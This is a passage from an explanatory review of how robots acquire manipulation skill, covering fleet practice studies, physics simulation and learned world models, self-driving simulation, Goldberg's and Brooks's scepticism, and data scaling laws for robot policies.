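On every task, the robots outperformed the average person steering them, so practice can evidently take a policy past typical human teleoperation. The operators varied widely, though, with success rates on phone packaging ranging from 25 to 95 percent across the six of them, and the best came close to the robots.

Larger fleets generally did better. On phone packaging, the success rate was 50.8 percent with four robots, 70.8 with eight, 86.7 with 16, 92.5 with 32, 95.0 with 64 and 98.3 with 96. The last gain, from six failures to two, could be chance, but the overall trend is clear. The fleets of four and eight ended up worse than the policy they started from, and the fleet of eight also got worse at stool assembly. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. Every robot practised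 for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the study can't separate the two effects. A small fleet that practised for longer might do just as well.

The study is good evidence that more experience helps, but the table's comparison with Recap is weak evidence that the study's method gets more out of each attempt. For phone packaging, Recap trained on 1,436 recorded attempts, only 458 of them new, while the 96 robots made 9,834 new attempts. The team also ran only one round of Recap, although Amin and colleagues saw box throughput fall after one round and double after two. And the policy had not gone through Recap's own form of pretraining. The 96 robots averaged about 102 attempts each, so a fleet of four would have made roughly 400, close to Recap's 458. At that scale, Recap reached 75.0 percent and the fleet method 50.8 percent, though Recap also had older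 data with human corrections.

The same study tested the RL token, a method Xu, Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2026 for learning quickly on a single robot. The large policy stays fixed, and a small network compresses the policy's internal picture of the scene into a short code, the token. A second small network learns by trial and error to adjust the large policy's movements, based on the token and the robot's joint positions. Because only small networks change, the robot can learn as it works. With 30 to 100 attempts per task and frequent human corrections, Yu and colleagues' version raised the average success rate from 81.0 to 85.0 percent. Nearly all the gain came from charging and packaging phones, and the success rate fell slightly on two tasks.

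### What people still did

In all three projects, people gave the first demonstrations, judged the outcomes and reset the scenes. In Recap and Learning While Deploying, they could also take over from the robot during practice. The 96-robot study used no corrections after fleet learning began, but people still had to label each of its 9,834 attempts and reset the scene. On average, about 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time outside the lunch break. Faults took up only 1.3 percent of robot time, so the other robots were probably waiting mostly for resets.

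People also did most of the teaching before fleet learning started. After training on demonstrations alone, the policies in that study succeeded 36.3 percent of the time on average. On phone packaging they succeeded only 1.7 percent of the time, which would have left the robots almost no successes of their own to copy. Human corrections raised the average to 81.0 percent, and the fleet's own experience added the last 16 points. Recap has a similar limit. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it explores little beyond what the starting policy already does and relies on that policy to act sensibly.

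Those who hold this view can reply that human attention limits training sooner than robot time does. Yu and colleagues trained robots with human corrections, and when they increased the number of robots from eight to 16, success at stool assembly fell from 80.0 to 63.3 percent. They think the supervisors' limited capacity may be one reason. Labels and resets take less skill than corrections, and real work makes some resets unnecessary. In a factory where robots fold boxes, for example, a new flat sheet of cardboard arrives each time, so nobody has to unfold the last box.

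This reply is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from practice sites. The exception is Recap's box data, which the team collected in a real factory. The 96 robots all worked at one collection site, where no business lost customers over a badly packed phone. A business would have to accept some failures while its robots learn, and Wang and colleagues note that their method does not yet account for safety.

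### Whether practice helps with new tasks

The view requires that practice at one job also help robots with other jobs. Practice at folding boxes, for example, should make it easier for them to wrap parcels or load a dishwasher. None of the three studies tests this.

These studies do show that gains carry over in narrower ways. Yu and colleagues' policies worked on robots of the same model that were not used in training. Amin and colleagues' laundry robot folded new items in a new home. Wang and colleagues varied the products, shelf layouts and instructions in their grocery tests, and their shared policy improved on all eight tasks at once. But each of these policies had already practised the task it was tested on. Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for every task and leave broader sets of tasks to future work. Ai and colleagues came closer to testing whether gains carry over to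 unpractised tasks. When they removed autonomous episodes from the training of π0.7, results got worse on every task they compared. But robots had already practised at least one of those tasks, box building.

If practice on one task does not carry over to others, people will have to demonstrate and correct every new task before robots can take over, and robots' own work will improve existing skills without adding many new ones. The transition could still happen, because every task would need its own practice. The 96-robot run took about 660 robot-hours for a single task. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take 660,000 hours, more than the half a million hours of human recordings behind GEN-1. Measured in hours, robots would then have learned mostly from their own experience, even though people had taught them how to begin each task.

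## The view that simulation will do most of the teaching

Practising a thousand tasks for 660 hours each would wear out many motors and require people to reset many scenes. A simulated robot doesn't wear out, and a program can reset its scene instantly. Some researchers and companies therefore expect robots to do most of their practice in simulation and need the physical world mainly for checks and corrections.

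Xue points out in *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model* that a simulator can also record exact touch and contact data, which real robots usually can't sense. Cost is another argument for simulation. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thinks companies can't afford to rely only on human operators at $40 to $60 an hour.

If this view is right, the transition to learning mostly from the physical world may never come. Simulated hours add to a robot's total training without adding physical hours, so if a company runs enough of them, physical hours never reach half the total. The transition might also matter less for safety, because robots would make most of their early mistakes in simulation, where nobody can get hurt.

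### Practice in a physics simulator

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every object in a scene. At each step, it adds up the forces from gravity, motors and contacts, then moves everything forward by a few thousandths of a second. Many copies of the scene can run at once, so a robot can gather years of practice in far less time.

A policy that practises in a single simulated world tends to learn that world's quirks. Developers therefore vary the conditions, a technique known as domain randomisation. Each attempt draws new values ξ for things like friction, weight and motor delay, and training looks for the policy π with the best average result:

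π\* = argmax E[R(π, ξ)]

Here R is the number of points the policy earns under conditions ξ. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points on a floor with good grip and none on a slippery one, while a careful gait earns 7 on both. Training only on the floor with good grip produces the fast gait. With an equal mix of the two floors, the fast gait averages 5 points and the careful one 7, so training produces the careful one. The robot can then cope with a real floor of unmeasured grip, as long as that grip falls within the range of the practice floors.

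### 140 years of soccer

The most striking recent result comes from the American company Skild AI, whose S1 model learned from videos of people, glove recordings, simulation and teleoperation. RoboticsTomorrow's *Skild AI Provides First Look at Its General-Purpose Robotic Brain* (2025) had already described the company's plan to pretrain on large-scale simulation and internet video, then add a targeted amount of real-world data.

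In September 2026, Skild announced that S1 had learned to play soccer. The model first practised drills, such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that each drill had its own reward and used a human reference. In self-play, S1 then played against recent versions of itself with scoring as the only objective, so its opponents improved as it did. According to Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the model learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle without a separate reward for any of these.

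After more than 140 years of simulated play, Skild moved the policy to a real humanoid, a Unitree G1, which played against people and other robots. The model sets the angle of every joint 50 times a second.

That is about 1.2 million hours, more than twice the length of the recordings used to train GEN-1. A fleet of 140 real robots would need a year of nonstop play to match it, and they would fall often early in that year.

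Skild expects self-play to make robots more capable than imitation can. Its precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0 after three days of playing the board game Go against itself. But software can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, whereas it can only approximate the physics of a real ball.

The announcement includes video of matches but no win rates or fall counts. As Humanoids Daily points out, Skild has yet to explain in detail how it moved the policy to the robot, and the result doesn't show any gain on commercial tasks. Google DeepMind had already transferred soccer skills from simulation to miniature humanoids by 2024. Skild adds self-play on top of a general-purpose model, and it plans to try the same in virtual construction sites, factories and homes.

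### Why walking transfers better than folding

Walking suits simulation because it depends mostly on the robot's own body, and the manufacturer knows the length and weight of each part. The ground is usually hard, and many different gaits work. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the robot can correct its balance on the next step.

Handling objects depends much more on things the developer doesn't know, such as how a particular sleeve bends or how slippery a wet plate is. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because the robot can't recover a plate that has slipped from its gripper.

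In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far three simulators are from reality. They filmed real objects with 16 motion-capture cameras, usually for 20 trials per task, and measured properties such as friction and stiffness. They then rebuilt 14 of the tasks in each simulator, using these values and otherwise default settings. Each score below is the difference between the simulated motion and the average real motion, divided by the typical difference between a single real trial and that average. A score of 1 means that the simulator was as close to the average as a typical real trial.

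| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal block on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Metal block sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Stretching satin | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Bouncing a rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Flinging satin | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Twisting soft foam | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |

The best simulators handle sliding and slow stretching well. They are much worse at sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids, and no simulator is best at everything. Soft objects also take more computation. One team had to simulate them at 900 steps per simulated second instead of 180 to keep the calculation stable.

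High scores don't always mean large errors in centimetres, because some real objects move almost identically every time. Tuning a simulator to one kind of cloth would probably also give better results than the default settings. But the good results for sliding blocks depended on measured friction. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such measurements, so friction remains a problem even when the simulator calculates it correctly.

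Skild trained its soccer player in Isaac Sim, where the bouncing ball was off by nearly 16 times the normal variation. The robot could still play, probably because it could watch the ball and adjust. A robot folding a shirt has fewer chances to recover.

Around the start of 2025, Xue conceded that simulators fell short at fine manipulation but expected research to more or less solve this within a year. The *GAUGE* results from August 2026 suggest this was too optimistic.

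### Practice in a learned world model

A world model learns to predict what will happen after an action, instead of calculating it from hand-written physics. One such model, DreamDojo, takes a robot's motor commands and generates video of the result without a physics engine or 3D models of the objects, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. A policy can practise inside such a model, or the robot can use the model to compare plans before moving.

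Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, took the second approach. The team, mostly from Meta and the Canadian institute Mila, used a fixed encoder that turns each camera image into a set of numbers z describing the scene. The world model g takes recent descriptions, actions a and joint positions s, and predicts the next description:

ẑₜ₊₁ = g(z up to t, a up to t, s up to t)

The program feeds each prediction back into the model to look several steps ahead. A person provides a photo of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into a description z_goal. The program then searches for the H actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

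a\* = argmin ‖ẑₜ₊H(a) − z_goal‖₁

Suppose a description has two numbers and the goal is (1.0, 0.5). A plan that leads to (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 away, while one that leads to (0.3, 0.5) is 0.7 away, so the first plan is better. The search starts with random plans, keeps the best, tries variations on them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes new pictures and plans again. With the largest model, planning takes several seconds, even on multiple processors.

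Zholus and colleagues trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the prediction error L follows a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of calculations used in training, E is the error that remains however large C gets, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A fit to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models very closely. With the constants for real-robot recordings, the error falls from roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ calculations to 0.26 at 10²¹, 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³. E is 0.218, so further increases in computing power alone would reduce the error very little. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered E, so part of it comes from the training method.

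Better prediction also led to better planning. In a simulated kitchen, models learned to move the gripper at around 10²⁰ calculations, but none could push an object towards a target until around 10²². On a real arm, the largest model succeeded at 67 percent of grasps, 50 percent of lifts and 27 percent of pick-and-place attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 managed 5, 0 and 53 percent, though it received written instructions instead of a goal photo and had extra training for that type of robot. These results are modest for such simple tasks, but the robot needed no task-specific training.

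Planning scores can also depend heavily on the test. topicqueue describes an independent check of another world model, LeWorldModel, in which the same trained model scored 84, 14 or 8 percent depending on the goals and step limits the tester set.

DYNA-2 is a robot policy that predicts both the next video frames and the next actions. Dyna Robotics compared it with the company's older vision-language-action model, training both on the same datasets for the same number of steps. At a customer site new to both models, 87 percent of DYNA-2's work passed the quality check, compared with 46 percent for the older model. This suggests that learning to predict video helps robots act. The result is weaker evidence about virtual practice, because DYNA-2's million hours of pretraining data were recordings of real people.

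How well a robot acts depends heavily on the quality of the predictions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) found that larger video models predicted better and that robots then acted better. But Chen (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, reports that existing models often predict the wrong motion in open-ended settings, which leads to wrong actions. Part of the remedy was further training on varied, carefully captioned manipulation videos. The resulting policy beat the strongest alternative by 18.5 percentage points on real tasks without task-specific training.

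General video models still get basic physics wrong. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave six of them a picture of a ball about to fall and measured its acceleration in the generated videos. Real gravity is 9.81 metres per second squared, and the closest model produced 1.84. Slow motion may explain some of the gap, since a ball filmed falling normally and played at half speed appears to accelerate at a quarter of the real rate. But a robot that practised in slow motion would close its gripper too late. A video that looks right is therefore not enough for training, though world models trained on robot data may do better.

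### Simulated and real driving

Driving companies already rely heavily on virtual miles. Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and "billions of miles in virtual worlds". Its real total had passed 200 million by August, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Even two billion virtual miles would be about ten times that. Tesla's robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving.

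Waymo's total of virtual miles doesn't separate training from testing. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo trains smaller, more efficient versions of its large simulation models to evaluate its driving system at large scale. The ratio of virtual to real miles is therefore not the ratio of simulated to real training data.

Waymo adapted its newest world model from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which had learned from a huge variety of videos. The model generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Engineers can change the weather, replay a recorded drive with a different decision, or simulate events Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

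One of Waymo's examples from February was a flooded street. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) reports that the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because some could not avoid flooded roads, and 3,871 in June over closed construction zones. DoNews argues that the world model alone isn't to blame, because even familiar hazards can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that training didn't cover. It says companies should turn each real failure into new training scenes.

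Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 percent, based on its own comparison of simulated and real driving. Two safety experts quoted in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) are sceptical of simulated data in general. Philip Koopman asks where the ground truth is when AI learns from AI, and Missy Cummings expects deaths if companies use simulated data both to build and to validate their systems. Waymo responds by citing its low crash rate on real roads, which is good evidence that a system with far more virtual than real miles can work. But simulation is weakest at modelling physical contact, which a car mostly needs to avoid and a household robot has to make all day.

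### How much real data a virtual world needs

The main objection to learning in a world model is that the model itself is learned from physical data. Levine's doubts about substitutes apply here too, but the more basic problem is that a robot can't learn from a model how an object behaves if nothing in the model's training data shows it. RoboJEPA was trained on 15,022 hours of video, counting each camera separately, nearly all of it from real robots. Zholus and colleagues conclude that they have almost exhausted this data, and that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, interaction data. A policy can also learn to exploit a model's mistakes. For example, if cups never slip in the model's predictions, the robot may learn to hold them too loosely.

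Supporters reply that a little real data can support a lot of virtual practice. Before RoboJEPA, a model called V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and then a small amount of robot data. With it, a real robot arm could plan how to reach a goal shown in a photo, without training on the task. *DreamDojo* (2026) similarly used 44,000 hours of first-person human video, followed by a much smaller amount of robot data. According to Rintamaki, the robot maker 1X used 900 hours of first-person video and only 70 hours of teleoperation.

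The most direct support comes from *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained one model on human videos to predict the results of actions and another to estimate how close a scene is to success, then adapted both to the robot using its own attempts. When the robot failed, the models generated and ranked corrections, and the policy trained on the best ones. Average success on seven real tasks rose from 40 to 81 percent without human intervention.

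This supports the claim that robots can learn more from each real attempt with a world model's help. But the robot still had to fail in the real world first, because those failures showed where its policy needed correcting. So virtual practice could easily take up more hours than physical experience, as it already does for Skild's soccer player. A fairly small amount of real data may be enough for walking, but handling cloth, food and other soft things will probably require much more, and that makes up a large part of the work people want robots to do at home.

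## The view that physical skill is still far off

Supporters of human recordings, robots' own work and simulation disagree about which source of data is best, but they all expect that enough data will produce skilled robots. Two well-known roboticists think this will take much longer than most companies claim. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have far too little data. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, argues that most developers are collecting the wrong kind of data.

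Neither thinks skilled robots are impossible. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. But in an interview with UC Berkeley News, which The Robot Report republished as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that robot surgeons and butlers won't arrive even within ten years. If the sceptics are right, the transition could still happen, but probably well after the 2020s. Both men have companies that sell more specialised robots, so they, like their opponents, have a commercial interest in this debate.

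### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of teleoperated robots at the time held about one year of recordings.

The conversion is easy to check for text. Potter writes that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. If we take 15 trillion tokens, three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, we get

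15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 780 million hours ≈ 89,000 years

of reading day and night. Companies had collected their one year of robot data in just under a year, so Goldberg calculates that at this rate a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

The rate is the easiest part to dispute. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* argues that bigger fleets and simulation would shorten the wait. The stock of data has also grown. Goldberg told Scallan in September 2026 that robotics had 10 to 100 years of data (*Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, 2026). That figure covers the whole field, while the earlier figure was for the largest single dataset, so the growth may be smaller than it looks.

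The result depends most on the assumption that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading, but it's hard to see why human reading speed should determine how much a robot needs to practise. Measuring the data in bytes gives a very different answer. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models were trained on. By that measure, a child sees as much data in about a month as there is in all the training text, and robotics closed the gap long ago. But bytes are a poor measure too, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before. The two measures differ by a factor of more than a million, so neither is much use for predicting a date.

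Goldberg thinks robots will need even more data than language models, because movement is more complex than text. In a conference talk reported in 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* (2026), he says text is a one-dimensional sequence, while two hands with 25 joints each already have 50 dimensions. Existing data is also less varied than it looks. He co-authored a paper on a dataset with 160,000 robot tasks, and says most of them amount to picking up one object and putting it on another.

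On the other hand, robots can start with some of what those 100,000 years of reading contain. Most of π0.7's parameters, for example, come from a model that had already learned from internet text and images.

### Ten million hours or 876 million

One hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. China Youth Daily's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (October 2026) gives a much lower estimate, reporting that robots need on the order of ten million hours of real-world data for their "ChatGPT moment". It also reports that the world has between a few hundred thousand and a million usable hours.

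| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording | Share of 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset, 2025 | 8,800 | 1 | 0.001% |
| GEN-1's recordings of people | 500,000 | 57 | 0.06% |
| DYNA-2's human video | 1 million | 114 | 0.1% |
| Chinese estimate of what robots need | 10 million | 1,140 | 1.1% |
| All of YouTube, according to Goldberg | 307 million | 35,000 | 35% |
| Goldberg's comparison with language models | 876 million | 100,000 | 100% |

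The two estimates may differ so much because they compare robots with different language models. GPT-3, the forerunner of the first ChatGPT, trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter. By Goldberg's conversion, that is about 16 million hours of reading, close to the Chinese figure. The newspaper doesn't explain where its estimate comes from, so the match could be a coincidence. But a robot that impresses people as much as ChatGPT did in 2022 is an easier goal than one that matches today's best language models.

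The Chinese figure also refers to high-quality data. Shi Mingwei, who works at a robot training centre in Beijing, told the newspaper that 10,000 hours of good data may matter more than a million repetitive hours. A colleague said robots may never have enough data, because the world keeps changing.

Both estimates concern general-purpose robots. Single tasks take far less data: the 96 robots reached 98 percent at packaging phones after about 660 hours of practice. Goldberg expects this kind of progress, and *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) describes robotics advancing one application at a time.

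Goldberg also doubts that substitutes can fill the gap. He considers simulation too inaccurate for handling objects, and the *GAUGE* measurements of cloth and soft foam mostly support him. He also thought software would not be able to extract precise hand movements from internet video for a very long time. That may still be true, but it matters less than it seemed to in 2025, because Ma and colleagues got large gains from a dataset of mostly internet video despite imprecise hand tracking.

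### Touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks thinks more data of the current kind won't be enough to teach robots dexterity, because it leaves out touch. He starts with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case engineers first converted the raw data into a form that kept what mattered, though the systems seem to learn from the raw data itself. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing it back.

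A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, researchers have numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles several matches and takes about four times as long.

The experiment shows that someone who learned a task with touch does worse without it. But as one of Brooks's readers objected, a machine that never had touch might learn to use other signals. Another reader recalled that critics once thought language models could never master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks replied to the first objection that he is arguing only against the plan announced by Tesla and Figure to learn from ordinary camera video alone, not against other sensors. This makes his claim more plausible but much narrower,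 since it doesn't rule out gloves or grippers that measure force.

Robots without a sense of touch have also done better than readers of Brooks's essay might expect. Physical Intelligence's robot makes espresso and folds boxes using only cameras and joint positions. Brooks did foresee some of this. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explains that a robot can fold shirts with a simple pinch grip and a precision of one to three centimetres. But fitting the lid on a phone box presumably takes more precision.

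The evidence is mixed on whether more human data improves robots' finger control. Yuan and colleagues found that adding much more of it did not consistently improve predictions of fingertip positions, but DYNA-2 learned to turn a lockbox key once it had enough human video. Brooks's argument is strongest for tasks where the hand has to work out of sight, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag.

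### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has published predictions with dates attached since 2018 and scores them himself. The table combines his latest verdicts from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, summer 2026).

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open, with very slow progress on jointed fingers |
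| A robot can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration 2026 or later, expensive product 2030 or later | No demonstration yet, and the product may come later |
| A robot can physically help elderly people with several tasks | 2028 or later | Correct (called early) |
| A robot in regular use can carry a parcel from a van into a house | 2028 or later | Correct (called early) |
| Robots in use are still far less dexterous than human hands | Beyond 2036 | Open (made in 2025) |

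This is a good record, but most of these predictions are fairly safe. A prediction of "2028 or later" counts as correct even if the robot never arrives, so it can fail only if progress is surprisingly fast. Brooks often finds he was too optimistic. Only the table's prediction about dexterous hands has a deadline, which is 2040.

Some of his descriptions of current robots are out of date. In January 2026, he wrote that humanoids could not recharge themselves, but Scientific American had already described one that swaps its own battery. He also wrote that acrobatic humanoids had no real-time sensing. Skild's soccer-playing robot now has to react to a moving ball and to opponents, though a soccer match is much simpler than a cluttered home.

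Brooks has not softened his position. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which he published in August 2026, argues that people confuse the speed of research with the much slower speed of deployment. In 1987 he heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. By 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". History is a reasonable starting point, but it can't show whether the new training methods work. Neither of his summer posts discusses GEN-1 or Learning While Deploying, which were both out by then.

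### From a demonstration to a product

Reliability is probably the sceptics' best argument, because it doesn't depend on how we count data. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a robot video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene that avoids everything the robot can't do. People also can't try the robots themselves, as they could with ChatGPT.

Goldberg told Scallan that a business needs both a high success rate and a short cycle time, and that each improvement gets harder near the limit. A robot that handles one item a minute and succeeds 99 percent of the time still fails about five times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9 percent, it fails about once every two shifts. According to The Robot Report, Generalist acknowledges that 99 percent is too low for some tasks.

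How reliable a robot must be depends on how much harm a failure does. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells parcel-sorting machines that drop a parcel a few times an hour. By 2025, they had sorted over 100 million parcels in 22 robot-years, or about 520 an hour. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4 percent. This is good enough for a warehouse where someone can pick up the parcel, but a care robot that dropped a person once in every 170 lifts would be unusable.

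The best results of 2026 come close to those of the parcel sorters. GEN-1 averaged 99 percent on three tasks, and the fleet-trained robots averaged 97 percent on five, but their developers chose the tasks and ran the tests. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory makes warehouse robots, says the real test is a year or two of operation at a hundred sites. Danescu also has products to sell, but his standard is sensible, and no published results for the new general-purpose models meet it.

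### Engineering first, then data

Goldberg proposes getting robots into paid work sooner by combining learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the robot's job into modules, such as estimating where an object is, planning a path for the arm and controlling the motors. They can test or replace each module separately, and some modules have mathematical guarantees. A learned model handles the parts that are hard to write rules for, such as choosing where to grip a crumpled bag.

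Once a robot is reliable enough for customers to buy, it records data as it works, and the company uses that data to improve it and teach it related skills. Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them this way, and Goldberg says Waymo's cars learned to merge onto highways the same way. He also cites Waymo as evidence that performance depends on more than data. In his 2026 talk, he estimated that Tesla has about 50 times as much driving data, yet Waymo tends to do better on measures such as how often a person has to take over. Waymo's cars also have lidar, as he acknowledges, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from engineering.

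Engineering takes time, and a module written for parcels may be useless for laundry. Goldberg's newest idea is to have language models do more of this work. The models write a program that people can read and check, instead of controlling the robot directly. If this succeeds, it could remove much of the engineering work needed to adapt a robot to each new job.

This remedy also leads to fleet learning. Ambi's 22 robot-years of data come to about 193,000 hours, more than 20 times the largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg cited in the same article. Nearly all of it is autonomous experience, because people help only when something goes wrong. But the data cover only a narrow range of tasks and took Ambi four years to collect. Collecting 100,000 years of data at that pace would take about 18,000 years, though a fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock could do it in ten years.

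Goldberg's route is slower because each application has to pay for itself before it supplies much data. The fleet studies suggest there may be a shortcut, since demonstrations and human corrections alone brought robots to an average success rate of 81 percent before they began to learn from their own work. That rate is too low for most businesses, so some engineering may still be needed before they would use the robots. But hours of paid work count towards the transition whether a neural network or an engineer's program chose the movements, and Goldberg's plan, if it succeeded, would produce many such hours.

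## How much data reliable skill requires

Goldberg's 876 million hours and the Chinese estimate of ten million both seem to rest on comparisons with language models. A more direct way to find out how much data robots need is to train the same kind of policy on increasing amounts and measure how fast it improves. Several teams have now done this with recordings of people, robot data and mixtures of the two. More data nearly always helped, but it is much less clear how much a robot would need to succeed 99 times out of 100.

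### The power law

In November 2025, Generalist released GEN-0, which had trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives this scaling law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, which the company counts in recorded movement sequences. L is the error that remains after post-training on a particular set of tasks, measured as the gap between the predicted and recorded movements. D_c is the amount of data at which the error would equal 1. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as data grows.

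Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−α). If α is 0.3, the error halves. If α is 0.1, it falls by only a fifth. Each further reduction by the same proportion again takes ten times as much data.

Scaling laws came to robotics late. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, went through 327 papers and found only 26 that measured the effect of data at different amounts. They fitted curves to the failure rates in these papers and added a constant E for the failures that remain however much data a robot gets:

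failure rate = (A / D)^α + E

Here A plays the same role as D_c. The average α was 0.276, which means that ten times as much data removes nearly half of the avoidable failures. The average was 0.389 for tasks the robots had trained on and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks. The best success rate in each study averaged 67 percent. Sartor and Thompson warned that 99 percent would be very hard to reach on such curves.

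### Predicting a movement and finishing a task

The error in Generalist's formula is an average over every recorded moment, not a failure rate, and in most moments the arm is crossing empty space. If a policy moves perfectly for 59 seconds and opens its gripper one second too early, its average error is small, but the cup still breaks. A policy can also get a bad score for a reasonable movement, such as reaching for the cup from the left when the person in the recording reached from the right.

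The evidence on how well prediction error tracks success is mixed. *EgoScale*, from an Nvidia-led team, found that the two were closely related. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that they did not always move together, and measured success directly instead. Generalist AI checked its own results with blind comparisons on real robots and found that more pretraining data led to more finished tasks.

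### What more data achieved

GEN-0's prediction error fell on all 16 sets of tasks as the pretraining data grew, provided the model was large enough. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. This is compatible with Xiaomi's conclusion that data matters more than model size, because even Xiaomi's smallest model was larger than the one that stopped improving. A large model also needs enough data. When Xiaomi trained its 5-billion-parameter model on only about 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error on new recordings fell at first and then rose, a sign that the model was memorising its data.

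*EgoScale* used between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, then about 100 robot demonstrations for most tasks. The tasks were hard ones for a robot hand, such as separating a card from a deck or drawing liquid into a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. This score gives credit for partial progress (picking up the syringe earns 0.1), so it doesn't mean that the robot finished 71 percent of its attempts. The team fitted the prediction error with a straight line in the logarithm of the data:

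L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error at 20,000 hours negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. D is presumably in thousands of hours, which puts the error at 0.024 for 1,000 hours and 0.015 for 20,000. Even with that correction, the line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten out before that. The team doesn't extrapolate beyond its data.

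*UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar line for a mixture of robot data and human video. That line would reach zero at about 41,000 hours, less than a tenth of what GEN-1 trained on, so a line that fits the measured range almost perfectly can still be useless a short way beyond it. In the same experiments, the average score in a simulated test with unfamiliar scenes rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000. Adding an equal amount of human video made results worse at first and began to help at around 1,000 hours. This fits Kareer and colleagues' finding that human video became useful only after broad training on robots.

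Wu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA on amounts of teleoperation data ranging from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested the results on 25 tasks. Success rose throughout that range, with no sign of levelling off. But the final model succeeded only 17 percent of the time on the full set of 100 tasks, even after post-training on each of them, and completed about 35 percent of the steps. On one type of robot, it completed one task in all 15 attempts but never completed many of the others.

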